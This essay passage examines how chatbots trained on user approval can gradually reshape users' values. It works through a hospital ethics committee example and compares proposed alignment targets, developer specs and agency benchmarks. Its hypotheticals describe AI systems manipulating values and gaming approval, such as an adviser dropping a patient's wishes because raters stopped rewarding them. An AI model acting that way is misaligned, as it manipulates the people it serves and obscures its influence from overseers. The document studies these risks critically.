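A simplified calculation, which holds users' tastes fixed, shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of a chatbot's advice initially puts career first and half puts family first, and users' picks multiply the odds of career-first advice by 1.5 in each training round. If none of the training data comes from the original even mixture, career-first advice makes up about 98% of the total after ten rounds. If half of the data in every round comes from that mixture, the career-first share levels off at about 59%.

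The drawback of this protection is that reference data keeps pulling the system towards the values of the people who supplied it. This is a partial version of judging by original values, and it would hold back Ines as well as Daniel. Old data also can't include opinions on questions that nobody had yet asked. Großmann still gives a reason to fix a target in advance: without one, people can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as misalignment. A developer could compromise by testing new systems against old preferences and investigating if the gap grows. Wei and colleagues tested their results on image generators and on GPT-2, a small, old language model, so it is unknown how much reference data a modern chatbot would need.

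Measuring influence directly would help to interpret such a gap. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out that data usually change both because the model affects people and because the world changes for other reasons. They study when retraining can keep up with both kinds of change. Keeping up is the goal in forecasting, but in alignment, a system that keeps up with changes it has caused may only be matching values it shaped itself. Developers therefore need to separate the changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

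Developers can estimate how much a chatbot's advice changes users' values by randomly giving some consenting users a version that asks them to answer moral questions themselves. If the weight people place on achievement rises by 3 points among these users and by 5 among the rest, ordinary advice accounts for about 2 points of the larger rise. The true effect may be larger, because the advice can also reach the first group through conversations with the second. Both groups would have to be large, because people often change their answers for no clear reason.

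Even an accurate measurement gives only the size and direction of a change. A developer who learned that an assistant had moved its users by 2 points could not tell from that figure how many were like Daniel and how many like Ines. To find out, the developer would have to ask users whether they endorsed the change, or adopt an alignment target that does more than record their current preferences.

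## Alignment targets that allow for changing values

In its eleventh year of using the AI system, the hospital ethics committee receives the file of a 79-year-old woman who can no longer speak for herself. An operation would give her a 70% chance of living another year, at a cost the hospital can afford. Three years ago she said she wanted to die at home, and her doctor promised to make sure she could. The committee no longer asks about patients' wishes or promises made to them. A system trained on the committee's ratings would recommend the operation without mentioning her wish or the promise, and the members would rate that advice highly.

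Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed at least five targets that don't simply follow the committee's current ratings. Most would bring the promise back into the discussion, but for different reasons, and each has problems elsewhere.

### Values from before the influence

The simplest alternative is to hold the system to the values the committee had before the hospital bought it. In the first year the members argued about what patients had asked for and what doctors had promised, so the system would raise both and probably advise against operating. This target is attractive because the AI can't change it. The minutes of the old meetings stay the same however much the members change, and the supplier could check the system against them every year.

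But old minutes leave out anything the members have learned since. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that a static objective may fail when circumstances change, for example when people become more aware of environmental damage and want to give it more weight. In ten years the hospital may have found better ways to relieve pain at home, or learned which decisions families come to regret. Even a committee that had never used AI would have changed its mind about some things.

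Developers could freeze only broad values, such as respect for a patient's wishes, and let their application change. But as Tzeng and Dignum describe, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same broad value. One person can defend a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, while another opposes it because its pollution is bad for the community. The committee could likewise claim that operating respects the woman's wishes because nearly everyone wishes to live. A more loosely worded value is less likely to become outdated, but it also rules out less.

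They would also have to choose a date. If the hospital's managers had already spent twenty years comparing costs and benefits, the committee's first-year values had also been influenced from outside.

### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a target that isn't tied to people's values at a particular date. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

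Yudkowsky extends this from facts to character. An AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It should act only where those improved wishes agree. He designed the rule for a superintelligence acting for all humankind, but it can also be applied to a committee. The system would estimate what the members would decide if they knew how earlier families had fared, had plenty of time, and were the people they hoped to be. A nurse who still hopes to be loyal to patients would probably send the woman home.

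The best argument for a target that allows values to change is that it lets people correct their mistakes, including those of the designers. Yudkowsky objects to giving an AI a short list of moral principles because the programmers might choose the wrong ones and leave no way to fix the error.

However, any extrapolation has to begin with actual people. If the members now hope to be efficient managers of scarce beds, more knowledge and time could make them more devoted to survival odds. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers choose the starting definition, and that different satisfactory definitions might lead to different final answers. Two parts of his rule help a little. Having people grow up "together" brings in patients and relatives, whose values the hospital's system may not have affected. He also wants people to decide which of their own desires the extrapolation should include,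 so a member could ask to have a change that came from the AI excluded, although a member who approves of the change wouldn't ask.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the other standard objections, which are that nobody knows how to build such a system and that people's improved wishes might not agree. A language model can guess what the nurse would want on reflection, but the guess may come from the model's own leanings. When Yun and colleagues had an AI infer people's values from a month of chats, it consistently overestimated how much they cared about self-direction.

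### Standards that come with a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than try to satisfy anyone's preferences as such. The hospital's system advises an ethics committee. A good human adviser in that role would mention the woman's wish and the doctor's promise even to members who had stopped asking about them and would give the adviser a lower rating for doing so.

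This target has the advantage of not depending on the approval of the people the AI serves. An accountant who falsifies a tax return has done the job badly even if the client is delighted. Such standards are also more definite than a guess about what someone would want on reflection, because professions have written many of them down and argued over hard cases.

Professions can be wrong, though. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors thought it proper to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. An AI that followed the profession's standards would have helped them do it. Professional standards can also narrow under the same pressures as anyone's values, as they did when law school admissions offices began to favour test scores. Some uses of AI have no established role whose standards the AI could follow. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage might be treating it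 as a friend, who may take sides, or as a counsellor, who usually shouldn't.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate the standards it is aligned with. This proposal answers some of these worries, but it makes the alignment target depend on how the negotiation works.

### Principles from a fair process

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people will go on disagreeing about values, and propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces. Patients, relatives, nurses, doctors and townspeople might agree on rules for the hospital's system before anyone knew whose case would come up. They would probably require it to report a patient's known wishes, since any of them might one day be the patient. The best argument for this approach is that the hospital could justify the result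 to people who dislike it. The woman's daughter may disagree with a decision and still accept that her side got a fair hearing when the rules were made.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. An invented vote shows how much can depend on that definition. Nine people rank three principles for cases in which a patient can't speak:

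| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The survival odds decide | Similar cases get the same treatment | The patient's earlier wishes decide |
| 3 | The patient's earlier wishes decide | Similar cases get the same treatment | The survival odds decide |
| 2 | Similar cases get the same treatment | The patient's earlier wishes decide | The survival odds decide |

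Three common voting methods give the group three different outcomes, without anyone changing their mind. If the principle with the most first choices wins, the group chooses survival odds, which get four votes against three for the patient's wishes and two for equal treatment. If the top two go to a run-off, the patient's wishes win by five to four. If the group compares the principles in pairs, equal treatment wins, beating survival odds by five to four and the patient's wishes by six to three.

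The objection is correct but not decisive. People who disagree about dying may still agree that the supplier shouldn't write the rules alone, and it is often easier to recognise an unfair process than a wrong value. Timing is a more serious difficulty here. If the hospital holds its meeting after everyone in town has spent ten years asking chatbots for advice, the participants will bring whatever values they have picked up. The meeting can be fair to all of them without revealing where those values came from.

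### Limits on the influence itself

*Constructive Alignment* makes the AI's influence part of the target. It treats alignment as a problem of control, in which an AI may try to improve a person's life only within limits on how it changes that person. It proposes five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the AI should not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against one another.
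- Reflective endorsement: the person should not look back and wish the AI had acted differently.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should not end up too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI should not worsen factual errors that shape what the person wants.
- Empowerment: the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

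The committee in its eleventh year could satisfy four of these. Members who care about only two things have little inner conflict. They don't regret how they got here. Their survival figures may be perfectly accurate, and the constraint on errors covers facts, not moral disagreement. Their ratings are also consistent, so the system can be confident about what they want and has less reason to keep their options open. Only bounded influence would clearly detect the change. It requires:

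gap in year t = distance between expected values with the AI and expected values under the baseline

sum of all the gaps ≤ B, and every gap ≤ δ

Suppose that survival and cost made up 40% of the committee's reasoning at first and would have stayed there without the AI, but that the AI adds five percentage points a year. The gap reaches 20 points in the fourth year, so if δ is 20, the AI breaks the limit in the fifth. To stay within the limit, it would have to start bringing up wishes and promises again long before the woman's case arrives.

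*Constructive Alignment* describes δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a sudden jump of 20 points in the first year would also pass. B, the limit on the sum, is stricter about sudden changes. After four years, the jump would have used up 80 points of B, compared with 50 for the gradual drift.

This target has the advantage of addressing what the AI does to people without requiring anyone to know the correct values. Its demands can also grow with a system's influence, so a spelling checker would need little attention and an adviser on every hard case would need a lot. The main difficulty is choosing the baseline against which to measure that influence. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline for some purposes and a human tutor for education, where the aim is to change the student. It concedes that comparing people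 with how they would have been without the AI is not enough when their existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. If the first-year committee had quietly given less weight to patients who drank, a strict limit on influence would have protected that prejudice.

### The argument from moral progress

Past moral progress also overturned people's values, often against their wishes. Yudkowsky points out that people alive today can remember when Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations. An assistant that preserved the values of a white bus passenger in 1950 Alabama would have helped keep buses segregated.

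This is a strong argument against freezing values or treating every large change as damage. It also rules out judging a change simply by whether people weigh fewer considerations afterward, because a good change can have that effect. Ending segregation, for example, meant that people stopped counting race as a reason for where someone could sit. *Constructive Alignment* adds that societies shape preferences on purpose, through schooling and public health campaigns, and that unequal power may already have distorted what people want.

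But the argument doesn't show that any particular change is progress. People judge past changes by their present values, and nearly every change looks good by the values it produced. The committee could likewise call its own change progress, on the grounds that its members used to be sentimental about promises and now save more lives.

How a change in values came about is more informative. Segregated seating on Alabama's buses ended after the people it harmed refused to ride, argued their case in public and won in court, while their opponents were free to reply. The committee members stopped mentioning promises because the recommendations no longer included them. Nobody had argued that promises don't matter, and the patients had no say.

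Historical changes in values don't always fit this contrast. Courts ordered desegregation before many white Southerners accepted it, and some never did. *Constructive Alignment* cites research finding that societies' values change partly because younger generations replace older ones. If change were legitimate only when argument persuaded every individual, much of what people now regard as progress would not count as legitimate.

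### Telling legitimate change from capture

One proposed criterion is that people should be aware that something is influencing them, as they were in the 30-minute exercise openly designed to make them value helping others. Secret influence is hard to defend because people can't resist it or argue with it. *Constructive Alignment* describes a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which changing what they saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, without any attempt to persuade them.

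Yet awareness is neither necessary nor sufficient. Children don't know how their parents are shaping them, but most parents do nothing wrong. In the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a warning about the writing assistant's bias didn't stop people's views from shifting. The hospital committee has always known that it uses an AI system, but it doesn't know how much its own reasoning has changed. A list of the considerations it discussed each year would therefore be more useful than a notice that AI was involved.

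Another criterion is that people should change their values for reasons they can assess. This would exclude the people in the tram experiment who accepted ChatGPT's verdict as readily without an explanation as with one. But a chatbot can mislead people even with good reasons, by leaving out those on the other side. A better check is whether the change depends on the reasons. Suppose a nurse stopped giving weight to promises because the AI had cited evidence that dying patients rarely remember them. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, going back to giving promises weight would suggest that the change depended at least partly on the evidence, while carrying on as before would suggest that it probably didn't.

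Even so, some good changes in values don't begin with reasons. People come to love music, or their own children, through experience, and Nguyen learned to value elegant climbs by trying them. Under a strict requirement for reasons, all of these changes would be suspect.

A seemingly more modest target is reversibility, which requires that people be able to go back if they decide a change was a mistake. But people may be able to go back and not want to. The committee could switch its system off tomorrow, but no member sees why it should. A change can also be good even if it is hard to reverse. Nobody thinks worse of the end of slavery because people would find it hard to return to their former opinions.

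Reversibility is more useful as a design rule than as a test of whether a change was legitimate. The hospital could keep its early minutes, discuss one case in ten before looking at the recommendation, and appoint some members from outside. These steps take little effort and don't require anyone to know in advance which changes are good. They would also mean that at least one member still knew how to argue the opposing view.

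The last criterion, later endorsement, is the most intuitive but the least reliable. It seems arrogant to object if people are glad that they changed, but the AI's influence may also have changed the standard they judge by. If so, more thorough manipulation gets a better score. *Constructive Alignment* has this problem because its second constraint evaluates everything the AI has done by the preferences the person holds at the end.

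Asking people more often doesn't solve this. If the committee reviews itself every year, members may accept a five-point move each time because it looks small compared with their current position. Ten such moves add up to 50 points, a change that members in the first year might have rejected.

Yudkowsky's concept of "distance" suggests a better procedure. He calls a volition short-distance if people would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. The hospital could give the woman's file to some retired members from the first year and some current members, and have each group read the other's reasons. If the retired members come to agree with the current ones after seeing ten years of outcomes, the committee has probably learned something. If the current members read about the promise and say they should have thought of it, they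 had stopped considering something they still valued. It would be worrying if the current members couldn't understand why anyone would bring up a promise.

Both groups might also understand each other perfectly and still disagree. The procedure then produces no verdict, and the committee should give more weight to the people its decisions affect, because its members' own endorsement doesn't settle what they owe to a dying woman.

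None of these criteria is enough alone, but they are useful together because they fail in different cases. Ines had long wished to care about more than her job, could follow what her assistant was doing, and could have gone back to working late. Daniel's assistant gave him no such chance to object, and it scored better once he had changed. Its better score is a reason for suspicion whatever Daniel says afterwards, because a system that gains from changing his values would have changed them whether or not that was good for him.

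### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now based on five values: being faithful to people's intentions, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

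In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI proposes something close to Yudkowsky's idea, but more limited. The model should consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may help people reflect, but it may not act on its prediction of what they would conclude.

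Yudkowsky similarly advises friends to accept Fred's decision if he has heard their argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky makes an exception for something as powerful as a genie, and doesn't think that warning Fred about a dangerous wish and then granting it helps him. OpenAI's approach keeps people in charge, which matters more if the model's predictions are poor or its own values are skewed. It offers less protection to people whose values have already changed, because they can hear the warning and sincerely dismiss it.

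For the woman's case, the Spec's guidance on care may matter more than its guidance on agency. Newsroom America reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following professional norms. The latter resembles the role-based target, and both would give the system a reason to mention the promise. But the guidance on agency consists of defaults, and according to Mowshowitz users can explicitly override any principle that the Spec places at their level. If a committee told the system to skip the questions and give its recommendation, the system might well comply. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because the sender will probably regret it by morning.

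Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, partly because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard is sensible for someone who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. For moral advice, it has the same problem as later endorsement, since reliance may change what a person would endorse.

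Both companies' models may not yet behave this way. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, which could matter for a product built for hospitals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a Reuters report, says in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods.

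### Testing models for influence on values

Researchers have begun to test models for some of this. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes how OpenAI began, with an earlier version of the Spec, to collect difficult prompts that test how well its models follow each principle. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, is more directly relevant because it scores models on six kinds of support for human agency, including whether they avoid manipulating users' values and leave important decisions to users. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best across the six but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single score for agency could have hidden the weakness that matters most here. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

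These tests evaluate a model's replies to prompts, not how those replies affect the people who read them. A model could pass every test and still narrow its users' values if each reply respected their choices but the replies kept leaving out the same considerations.

Developers could check for that without involving patients by giving a model a long series of invented hospital cases, each with a promise or a wish in it. Simulated committee members would gradually stop responding to those details and start rating them as irrelevant. A model that follows approval would eventually stop mentioning the promises, while one that meets the standards of its role would still briefly mention the promise in the last case and let the committee decide what to do about it.
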